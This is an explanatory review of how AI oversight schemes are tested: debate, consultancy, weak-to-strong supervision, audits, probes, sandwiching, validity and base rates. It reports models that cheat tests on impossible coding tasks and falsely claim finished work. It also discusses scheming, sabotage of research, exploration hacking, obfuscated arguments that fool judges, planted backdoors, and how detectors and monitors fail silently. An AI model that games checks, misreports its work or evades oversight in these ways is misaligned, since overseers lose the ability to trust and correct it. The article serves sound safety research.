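# Evaluating AI oversight schemes beyond well-specified test settings

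## What an oversight scheme is and how it is usually tested

An oversight scheme is a procedure that people or weaker AI systems use to supervise, audit or monitor an AI system whose work they cannot fully check. The term covers who judges the work (the overseer), what help the overseer gets and what happens as a result of the verdict. Much of the research is called scalable oversight, meaning supervision that should keep working once AI systems outperform the people who supervise them.

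Code review is an example of AI oversight that already seems ordinary. Suppose a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, has written changes to a company's software. A programmer at the company has to approve or reject them, although the model programs better than she does. She reads the code, runs the automated tests, asks the model some questions and approves the changes. The oversight scheme consists of the programmer as overseer, the tests and the model's answers that help her decide, and her approval, which sends the code into the product.

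It is hard to tell whether the scheme worked. Her approval was right if the code is sound, but she can't establish that it is. The tests catch only faults that somebody thought to test for. If nothing breaks for six months, the code may still contain a flaw that no one has triggered. If she rejects the change, it never runs, and nobody learns whether it would have been fine. Her confidence is weak evidence, since a persuasive explanation of faulty code would also raise it. A second reviewer who programs better than the model could settle the matter, but the company presumably has no such person, or it would have given them the job in the first place.

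Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe an extreme case in which a future assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, argue that the tasks that need scalable oversight are by definition hard for people to evaluate, so people will also struggle to verify that an oversight method succeeded.

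Researchers therefore use substitutes. They choose a task whose correct answers they already know, make sure the overseer cannot find those answers alone, run the scheme, and count how often its verdicts match the answers (the ground truth). This makes scoring easy, but the score only measures performance on the substitute, and someone still has to argue that the result applies to the programmer and her code. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it.

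### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali system replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the exchange ends, rather than survey everything relevant to the two destinations.

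A mathematical example from the same work shows why a weak judge might be enough. One system states how many prime numbers lie below an enormous number, too many for the judge to count. It must also state how many lie in the lower half of that range, which implies a figure for the upper half. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half is also false, and the opponent says which. The two systems repeat this with the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether that number is prime.

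Irving and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised judge who can do only quick computations. If the judge just checks one system's answer, the method can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With perfect play on both sides, debate can solve problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and includes every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation runs. They call this only an analogy. The practical proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

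Tests of debate usually use a simplified version of it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters read a science-fiction story and were assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short verbatim quotations they chose to reveal.

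The same work introduced consultancy as a baseline, a simpler procedure to compare the scheme of interest against. A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge asks it questions and then decides. The design assigns the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, so if the story says that mutineers threw the captain off his ship, the consultant may have to persuade the judge that he left willingly. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the method rewards any answer that sounds true.

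*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this assigned consultancy from open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. The paper also uses a simpler baseline, direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without help from a stronger model.

The programmer's situation is much closer to open consultancy than to anything else described so far. One model wrote the code, nobody told it to defend bad work, and no opponent is there to criticize it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in consultancy. Some researchers therefore now study open consultancy in its own right. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants received either open consultancy alone or open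 consultancy plus an intervention. The kind of consultancy a study used matters, because a consultant that must argue for the wrong answer half of the time poses a very different problem from one that is wrong only when it makes a mistake.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

In debate and consultancy the overseer judges answers, whereas in weak-to-strong supervision the overseer labels the data used to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model ends up better than its labels. Burns and colleagues test this with a small model in place of the human. They first train the small model on correct labels for a task, such as judging whether a sentence expresses a favourable opinion, and then have it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. Next they train a much larger model on those flawed labels. Separately, they train the larger model on correct labels to establish a ceiling for its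 performance. Their measure of success, performance gap recovered, is the fraction of the gap between the small model's score and this ceiling that the larger model closes when trained on the flawed labels.

The large model could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues see a reason to expect better, because a model that can write complicated code should already have some internal knowledge of whether the code does what the user asked, so training on the labels only has to bring out that knowledge. In code review, the labels would be the programmer's approvals and rejections, some of them wrong.

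### Audits, planted faults and probes

An alignment audit is an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Researchers test auditors on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault. For example, they might train a coding model to weaken password checks whenever a request mentions a certain customer, then give it to auditors without telling them about the fault. The auditors question the model, or examine its training data or internal workings if they have access, and they succeed if they can name the fault.

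A test can also plant the fault in a piece of work instead of in the model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) describes a game in which one model inserts a backdoor, a piece of hidden behaviour, into a working program, and a second, typically less capable model inspects the result. Of the tests in this section, this one looks most like code review. The attacking model wins if the program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong output on an input that the attacker specifies, and the inspecting model does not judge it suspicious.

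Some oversight schemes rely on a detector, most commonly a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. To build a probe for truth, researchers feed the model statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", record the activations and fit a classifier that separates the true statements from the false. They can then apply it to a claim whose truth they do not know, such as the coding model's claim that its change leaves the login page unaffected. Anwar and colleagues warn that the training statements may contain incidental regularities that the probe may rely on. If the false statements were longer, for example, a probe could score well by detecting length.

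### Sandwiching

The idea behind many of these tests comes from a blog post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Cotra started with the example of GPT-3, a language model of the time, which had been trained on so much medical text that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum. By default, though, it tended to imitate such a stranger. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had.

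Such a model is better than some people and worse than others, so she proposes "sandwiching" it between the two groups. The less able people try to get expert-level work out of the model, using any aids they can devise, such as other models that explain technical terms or a way of splitting the problem among many workers. The more able people supply the standard. In one of her examples, expert software engineers first provide demonstrations and feedback to train a model to write short functions. People who cannot code then try to match that performance using a process of their own, and the experts serve as the second reviewer that was missing from the code-review problem.

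The experts can take part only at the end. In the discussion under the post, Cotra agreed with a reader that the less able group should train the model without any expert data. This condition matters because the real problem has no experts whose knowledge could leak into the training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a cycle in which the non-experts work until they are convinced they have succeeded, and only then hear from the experts.

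Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, for which no formula or existing dataset defines a good result. Much of the later work instead used tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues, for example, describe their design as a simplified form of sandwiching in which fixed labels replace the expert group. An answer key is cheap, fast and consistent, but using one leaves out the part of the problem that Cotra cared about most.

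Sandwiching also stops being possible once a model is better than everyone at a task. Cotra raises this in an appendix and says she is very unsure what would come next. She starts by assuming that methods that let less able people reproduce the judgements of more able ones have a good chance of still working once there is no longer a more able group. That may be true, but a sandwiching experiment cannot confirm it, because scoring the experiment requires the more able group.

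### What makes a setting well specified

A well-specified setting is a test in which the task, the correct answers and the kinds of failure are fixed and known to the experimenter in advance. Six features are typical of such settings, though few tests have all six and each is a matter of degree.

- The experimenter knows the answers. Reading-comprehension questions come with a key, and whoever trained a model organism knows what is wrong with it. In real use nobody holds the key, and on some questions the experts would disagree about what belongs in it.

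- The overseer picks from a fixed set of options, often just two. Kenton and colleagues make theirs by pairing the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. A code reviewer faces a change that could be wrong in ways that no one has listed.

- The data are balanced, so that right and wrong answers turn up about equally often. Real faults may be rare, and if one change in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer who catches 90% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will raise about eleven false alarms for every fault she finds.

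- The experimenter makes the gap between overseer and model, by withholding a story, setting a time limit or using a small model as the overseer. Outside the laboratory the gap comes from differences in skill, reasoning and knowledge, and the overseer may not know where it lies.

- Somebody planted the fault, which means that somebody was able to think of it. Engels and colleagues concede that their backdoors are simpler than real exploits and often obvious to people. A real attack on a codebase can run across several files, and a fault that arises by accident in training need not resemble anything on an experimenter's list.

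- The model does not adapt to the overseer. In the tests by Kenton and colleagues, an existing model plays debater or consultant because a prompt tells it to, and no training rewards it for winning over that particular judge. They add that its earlier training had favoured honesty, which may make it a poor advocate for a false answer. When developers train a model on an overseer's verdicts, the training reinforces whatever the overseer approves, including the mistakes that she fails to notice.

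## Stating what the test is meant to show

A score from a test with those six features can still be evidence about the programmer and her code, but only with a supporting argument, which whoever runs the test should write down beforehand. The argument should state the claim about real use, the claim the test can support, and the assumptions needed to infer the first from the second.

Suppose her company is considering giving its reviewers a critic, a second model that reads each change and points out possible faults. The company wants to claim that, with the critic, fewer than one in five hundred approved changes will contain a serious fault. To test this, it asks reviewers to judge 400 short programs, half of which contain a planted fault. Reviewers with the critic judge 85% of the programs correctly, and reviewers without it 70%. This result supports a smaller claim, that the critic added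 15 percentage points of accuracy on programs and faults like these.

The two claims are in different units. To convert one into the other, the company needs to know what share of real changes is faulty. That can't be learned from the test, because the company set the share of faulty changes in it at half. If one real change in a hundred is faulty, and reviewers err equally often on faulty and sound code, then reviewers with 85% accuracy let through about one fault per 560 approved changes, which meets the target. If one in ten is faulty, they let through about one per 52. The other assumptions are harder to quantify. For example, real faults have to resemble the planted ones, and the coding model must not learn what gets past the reviewers.

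*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks, describes a similar chain. Researchers turn a phenomenon into a task, score the task with a metric, and use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. An unnoticed weak link can leave the claim unsupported, even if the scoring is careful.

### Internal, construct and external validity

Internal validity is the degree to which the scheme itself caused the difference in the results. If the reviewers with the critic also spent twice as long on each program, the extra time may explain the fifteen points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists threats specific to AI. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, which would make the critic look less useful than it is, or the developer may update the model halfway through the study.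 Researchers can address some of these threats by keeping the model version fixed and monitoring participants. The guidelines treat statistical strength separately and set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. The company wants to measure whether reviewers can tell sound code from faulty code. If whoever planted the faults gave the altered variables odd names, the score partly measures how well reviewers notice odd names. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) breaks construct validity down into questions that also apply to oversight. One is whether the score agrees with other measures of the same thing, for example whether reviewers who do well on planted faults also catch accidental ones. Another is whether the score can be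 distinguished from measures of other things, such as general programming skill. The review omits a further check, comparison with an accepted standard, because no such standard exists for the behaviour it covers. Oversight of work that nobody can fully check also lacks an accepted standard.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, models and workplaces. A critic that helps contractors with short puzzles may not help employees who maintain a payroll system. The guidelines for randomised trials ask researchers to state the population, task, organisation and AI system to which they expect their result to apply, and to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration.

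### The code-review test, feature by feature

Comparing each feature of the test with the company's ordinary reviews makes the assumptions easier to find. In the table, "too high" means that the test probably overstates how well reviewers would do in practice.

| Feature of the test | How real use differs | Probable bias in the score | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the programs are faulty, and reviewers know it | Faults are rare, and reviewers expect to find none | Too high: people search harder when they expect a fault | Slip a few known faults into the normal review queue, and remove them before release |
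| A model planted the faults on request | Most faults come from the coding model's own misunderstandings | Too high if planted faults look out of place, too low if the planting model hid them unusually well | Repeat the review on old changes whose faults surfaced later |
| Each program fits on two pages | A change can touch many files, and the fault may lie in how they interact | Too high | Use longer programs and plot accuracy against length |
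| The answer key counts every program without a planted fault as sound | Any program may contain faults that nobody planted | Too low: a reviewer who flags a real but unplanned fault loses a point | Ask experts to inspect the "sound" programs that reviewers rejected |
| Reviewers are contractors with twenty minutes per program | Employees know the code, but have a queue and a deadline | Unclear | Run the test with employees in a working week |
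| The coding model stays the same | The company trains later versions on the reviewers' verdicts | Too high, and probably more so after each round | Train a copy on the verdicts, then score its work against a key kept out of the training |

The third column is a matter of judgement, and someone who knows the company might dispute parts of it. The further tests also have gaps. Testing on old changes whose faults surfaced later leaves out the faults that never surfaced, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

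How much a bias matters depends on the claim. If the company only wants to know whether the critic is worth buying, the reviewers' extra alertness may matter little, because it helps them with or without the critic and so partly cancels out of the fifteen-point difference. The effect of clumsily planted faults may not cancel, because the critic could be especially good at spotting them. If the company wants to promise its customers a fault rate, none of the biases cancel, so every row in the table matters.

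### When nobody can judge the result

Every further test in the table assumes that somebody can eventually tell a faulty change from a sound one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers work where this may not be possible. In its scenario, AI agents take over more and more of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. The agents also help estimate the probability that the next, more capable model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

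They contrast fuzzy tasks, the kind Cotra wanted for sandwiching, with crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem. Some fuzzy tasks are harmless because people are good at them, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus. Problems arise with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to a different model, a question of external validity.

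Developers might train agents for such work on a training proxy, a related task that is easier to score. For example, if the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, the proxy could be to predict the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations. The two are "tightly coupled" if performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task. Both the coupling and the performance must also hold up in deployment, but Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this because developers can keep training on data from deployment. Tight coupling is harder to ensure. If the existing evaluations measure honesty badly, an agent that predicts them perfectly has also learned their mistakes. To discover this, someone would have to judge the experiments that the agent designs, which nobody can do reliably.

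Human approval doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the coding model writes 1,000 changes, of which 100 have faults the programmer can see and another 50 have faults she can't. She approves 900 changes, and 50 of those (5.6%) are faulty. The company then trains the model on her verdicts until the visible faults disappear. She now approves all 1,000, and 5% are faulty. Her approval rate has risen from 90% to 100%, but the code she approves is hardly any better. If training had instead turned half of the visible faults into ones she can't see, 10% of the approved changes would be faulty, and her approval rate would still be 100%.

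Bowkis and colleagues offer some evidence that models already produce such work. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reports finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples. These conditions are extreme, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are fairly easy to catch. The figures show that models will produce work that looks finished and isn't, but not that reviewers will miss it.

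Passing several tests can also be weaker evidence than it appears, because the tests may share a false assumption. Suppose a bad oversight scheme has a 30% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about six in a million. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten share a false assumption under which any scheme would pass, its chance of passing them all is at least one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be common, since the agents share training data, the reviewers share biases and the studies share methods.

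How widely this applies depends on how soon mistakes are discovered. Bowkis and colleagues cite the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, as a mistake that experts shared. But experiments eventually led physicists to abandon the ether, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated trial corrects most errors in most fields. They treat alignment differently because the first visible sign of a mistake could be the deployment of a dangerous system. At the programmer's company, this argument has little force for a fault that breaks the login page, which is discovered within hours, but much more for a backdoor that does nothing for a year.

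Their own research proposals also rely on known answers. They suggest sandwiching, and testing agents on research problems that people solved after the agent's training data ends. Both are sensible, but somebody can judge the results. The question is whether performance on these tasks is tightly coupled to performance on work that no one can judge.

The best reply, Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), came out a few months earlier. Writing about alignment work at Anthropic, Leike argues that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They will be able to understand what such a model does because it works at their level and in their field. He adds that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, using performance gap recovered for weak-to-strong supervision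 and automated audits for models in use.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives this reply more support. He thinks much alignment research is like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that automated researchers could do a great deal of it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Anyone who thinks people could solve alignment unaided must also think people can recognise a solution. But when we judge a colleague's paper, he adds, we usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and we may lack that reason with an AI system.

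The reply holds for work whose errors a careful reader would find. It doesn't solve the approval problem, because a reader can follow every line of a change and still miss the fault, particularly after training has removed the faults that readers notice. Leike also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although it devoted much of that year's scalable-oversight research to them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the methods had nothing to improve. If he is right, the need for labels led the team to use tasks on which results are weak evidence about the hard ones.

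### Why a pass and a failure carry different weight

Narrow tests remain worth running. A test with an answer key can run overnight, and other groups can repeat it with their own methods and compare the results. It can also expose a bad idea quickly. If the critic adds nothing on 400 toy programs, the company can skip a six-month trial. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) distinguishes between asking whether a tool can work and asking whether it makes a difference when people use it. The study also notes that realism has a drawback. Research in a real classroom loses students who drop out or change classes, which weakens its internal validity. A company that tries the critic on live work will have similar trouble with staff who change teams.

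When the setting favours the scheme, failing the test is much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose the company thinks the critic has a 50% chance of working in real use. Suppose also that a critic that works would pass this easy test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 70% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the critic works from 50% to only 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%.

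The asymmetry depends on the first of those numbers, because a failure means much less if a good scheme would often fail too. Suppose the company used a weak model as the critic, so that a sound scheme would pass only 60% of the time and an unsound one 40%. A failure then lowers the probability that the scheme is sound from 50% to 40%, and a pass raises it to 60%. Poor elicitation, where the experimenters don't get the model to perform as well as it can, has the same effect. So does a task on which no help could make a difference, as Leike suspects of his labelled fuzzy tasks. The rows of the table marked "too low" are further examples, since a bad answer key can penalise a good scheme even when the test is favourable in most respects.

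An experimenter can often find out which kind of failure it was. Since she knows the fault in each faulty program, she can write the ideal criticism herself and give it to the reviewers. If they then decide correctly, the critic model was the weak part, and the scheme is worth testing again with a better one. If they still approve the faulty code, a stronger critic is unlikely to help.

### Giving theory more of the weight

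If success in a favourable test is weak evidence, and unfavourable tests need answers that nobody has, one option is to rely less on tests. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They describe theirs as the first safety case sketch for AI whose central evidence is theory about training rather than the results of empirical evaluations. One reason to look beyond experiments is that studies of debate have found gains when the debaters know more than the judge, but so far not when that advantage is small or absent. Most of these studies also used the same dataset of reading questions.

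In their sketch, an AI company uses an agent to do AI research inside a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example with false results. The developers train it through debate, and argue for four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy.
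- At that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- The fraction stays small in use, because the developers go on training the system by debate.
- Errors at that rate are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The theory supports the claim about wrong answers. It starts from a hypothetical process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument on a question and has a human judge decide at the end of each line of argument. It would be too large to run, but Buhl and colleagues hypothesise that it would mostly reach the truth. They want a proof that one debate between good players gives nearly the same answer as the whole process. With such a proof, the developers would not need an answer key for each question.

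Obfuscated arguments threaten the proof. A dishonest debater can split a claim into, say, a hundred subclaims, one of them false, so that neither side can feasibly work out which. The opponent knows something is wrong but can't point to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol to address this. One system, the prover, supplies the subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. Roughly speaking, the estimator doesn't have to find the false subclaim, because it can spread its doubt by giving each of the hundred a probability of 99%.

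This only works if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities don't overturn it. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to show that real research questions have stable conclusions, and they leave the box for that evidence blank in their diagram. If the conclusion isn't stable, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

Several other assumptions need to be tested by experiment. One is that the model doesn't engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody currently knows how to rule this out robustly. As one check, they suggest freezing one debater, training the other further against it, and seeing whether the frozen one starts to lose.

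The human judges must also be free of large systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a shared bias won't. Researchers could measure judges' errors in mathematics, where they can check the answers, though Buhl and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. This part of the safety case would therefore still depend on a test in a well-specified setting. Argument itself may also be inadequate, because good researchers know some things from having seen many cases and may be unable to defend them step by step.

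The claim about harm depends on how many bad actions an agent takes in a run and whether it can coordinate with other runs. An agent that takes 500 actions with a 1% error rate will take about five bad ones. If sabotage would require fifty, the run is probably safe, unless the agent can coordinate with other runs to spread the fifty among them.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Even so, the theory lets researchers ask narrower questions than whether debate works, such as whether judges share a bias on a certain kind of question. If an experiment on one of these questions fails, it shows which part of the argument needs repair. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in industries with long experience of safety cases use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards,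 whereas AI researchers have tended to write them after development, as a justification for deployment. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues avoids part of this criticism because it specifies how developers would train the system and keep training it in use. But it examines only one route to harm in detail, sabotage through research papers, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre for separate arguments.

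## Choosing tasks when correct answers are rare, disputed or missing

After writing down a claim, the evaluator has to choose tasks to test it on. Tasks with an answer key are convenient, but their datasets tend to be tidy in other ways too: right and wrong examples are about equally common, every question has an answer, and right answers differ from wrong ones in little besides correctness. An oversight method can depend on these properties without anyone noticing.

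In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conveniences one at a time to study methods for getting true answers from a model on questions that people can't answer. Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct labels. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains on easy questions whose answers people know, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. In code review, either method might show that the coding model internally marks a change as faulty even when the programmer sees nothing wrong.

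### Finding truth without labels

One of the methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a claim such as "this solution is correct", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" copy and the average "No" activation from every "No" copy, which should remove most traces of the words themselves. Then it searches for a direction in the activations along which the two copies get confident, opposite scores. Truth should show this pattern because a claim and its denial can't both be true. But any other property that flips between the two copies would show it too, and CCS can't distinguish such a property from truth.

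A simpler probe uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences between the two copies vary most. Bootstrapped prompting uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The model labels some examples, the next prompt includes those labels as worked examples, and the model labels the data again. This cycle repeats several times. For easy-to-hard generalisation, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They compared all these methods with a probe pointing in a random direction as a floor and with methods that had the correct labels as a ceiling.

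The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. Current models are far more capable, so the score differences between datasets are more informative than the scores themselves.

### A feature more conspicuous than truth

Several of the experiments use GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. For each problem, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution and had to say which was better. Canavan and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The professor's opinion therefore carried no information, but most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suspect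 that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because agreement with a person is more salient to the model.

Another test used public statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers correctly followed the political labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones, except for some probes that combined many PCA directions. The result was similar for online comments, where most methods tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked only about explicitness.

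If truth is the feature that stands out most in a dataset, a method that finds the truth and a method that finds whatever stands out most will get the same score. In code review, the obvious alternative to correctness is whether a reviewer would like the code. If the likeable programs in a test are mostly the ones that work, a probe that detects likeability will appear to detect correctness. The evaluator needs some examples where likeability and correctness differ, such as ugly code that works and elegant code that doesn't.

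### Few bad examples, or none

When people monitor an AI system for sabotage, most of the examples they collect will be harmless, and they may have no harmful ones to train on. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. They kept the test data unchanged and scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

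CCS and the PCA probe did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on balanced data, but they did as well or better when trained only on incorrect ones. The second result surprised Canavan and colleagues because, if every solution is wrong, every "Yes" copy is false and every "No" copy is true, so subtracting the averages should remove the information about truth along with the traces of the words.

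A more realistic dataset, Ctrl-Z, consists of sequences of ten operating system commands. In the malicious sequences, an AI agent downloads and runs dummy malware while appearing to do its assigned task. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger Llama model. The imbalance can't affect this probe because it doesn't use the Ctrl-Z training data. But with the smaller model it scored only 0.67, whereas CCS scored 0.75 with the same model on balanced data.

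In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog about the same work, Canavan and colleagues add that scores on Ctrl-Z were already low with balanced data, partly because of conspicuous features such as length. Imbalance alone therefore doesn't explain the Ctrl-Z failures.

Canavan and colleagues also disclose in an appendix that a weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and no steps in the malicious ones. A detector could therefore raise its score by recognising the weaker model's style, which would be useless against a real attacker. Anyone who builds a test from existing records should check for similar differences between the good and bad examples that result from how they were produced.

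### Questions without a right answer

Some questions are too hard for the model, and some have no correct answer. A useful method should give confident scores when the model knows the answer and uncertain scores otherwise. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing GSM8K solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. Correct solutions should get very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

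Relative confidence is the share of the total variation in a method's scores that comes from variation among its maths scores. It approaches 100% if the method spreads the maths scores widely and keeps the political ones near the middle, and it is 50% if the method treats both kinds of question identically. Some methods scored above 0.8 AUROC on the maths, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% relative confidence.

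CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics, an easy distinction that has nothing to do with truth. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. An evaluator who looked only at the maths questions would have rated bootstrapped prompting highly.

### Two attempted repairs

Canavan and colleagues hoped to improve the methods in two ways. The first was to combine the scores of 128 or 256 probes, since truth might be one of the next most conspicuous features in the data even if it isn't the most conspicuous. They weighted each probe by whether it usually agreed with the others or by its performance on the easy labelled questions. The second was to train a single probe on the hard unlabelled questions and the easy labelled ones together, so that the hard questions would supply the candidate features and the easy labels would exclude the irrelevant ones.

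Both approaches sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. For example, ensembles of PCA probes resisted the influence of political leaning in the factual statements but did not solve the problem with online comments.

Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, weak-to-strong methods, or a model that deliberately interferes with the probe. They acknowledge that nobody would naturally mix school arithmetic with political opinion, and that some methods could sort examples by source because the two differ so much. One remedy they mention but didn't try is to estimate labels with a weak classifier and use them to rebalance the training data. This could also fail if the weak classifier picked up on a conspicuous feature.

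Two details of the set-up also affect how to read the scores. An unsupervised probe finds a direction but doesn't identify which end means "true". Canavan and colleagues used whichever end gave the higher AUROC, which requires correct labels, so a user without labels might get worse results. They also chose which layer of the model to read based on CCS's performance on the unmodified GSM8K problems, which favours the original data and may exaggerate the drop in scores on the modified problems.

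Neither detail undermines the main result, which is that good scores on tidy data had hidden large weaknesses. Canavan and colleagues worry most about silent failures. If a method is meant to notice an AI system breaking the law in ways people would miss, nobody can check whether it does, and it may appear to work until something goes badly wrong.

### Base rates and precision

AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad cases are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But it doesn't measure precision, the share of alarms that are real, which users also need to know. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty code changes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 changes.

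| Share of changes that are faulty | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| One in ten | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| One in a hundred | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| One in a thousand | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer faults to find, while nearly all the changes are sound and could be flagged by mistake.

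Whether 1.8% is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. The company would have to inspect about 56 flagged changes for each fault it found. At ten minutes per change, that is over nine hours, which is reasonable for a backdoor in a payment system but far too long for a misplaced button. If every alarm automatically blocked the change, the company would lose 4,995 sound changes to stop 90 faulty ones. The unflagged changes, however, are much safer, since only about one in 9,500 is faulty instead of one in a thousand.

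To reach 50% precision in the bottom row while catching 90% of the faults, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of sound changes. A test with 200 sound programs can't establish such a low rate. Even if the detector flags none of them, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 1.5%. To rule out a rate above 0.09%, the company would need to test about 3,300 sound programs with no false alarms.

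Tests for rare faults need far more fault-free examples than a balanced dataset provides. The evaluator should also report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because readers can't calculate precision at a different base rate from "93% accurate" alone. The base rate has to come from real use, usually by sampling. Even then, the calculated precision will be wrong if reviewers search less hard when faults are rare.

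### Why deception is hard to label

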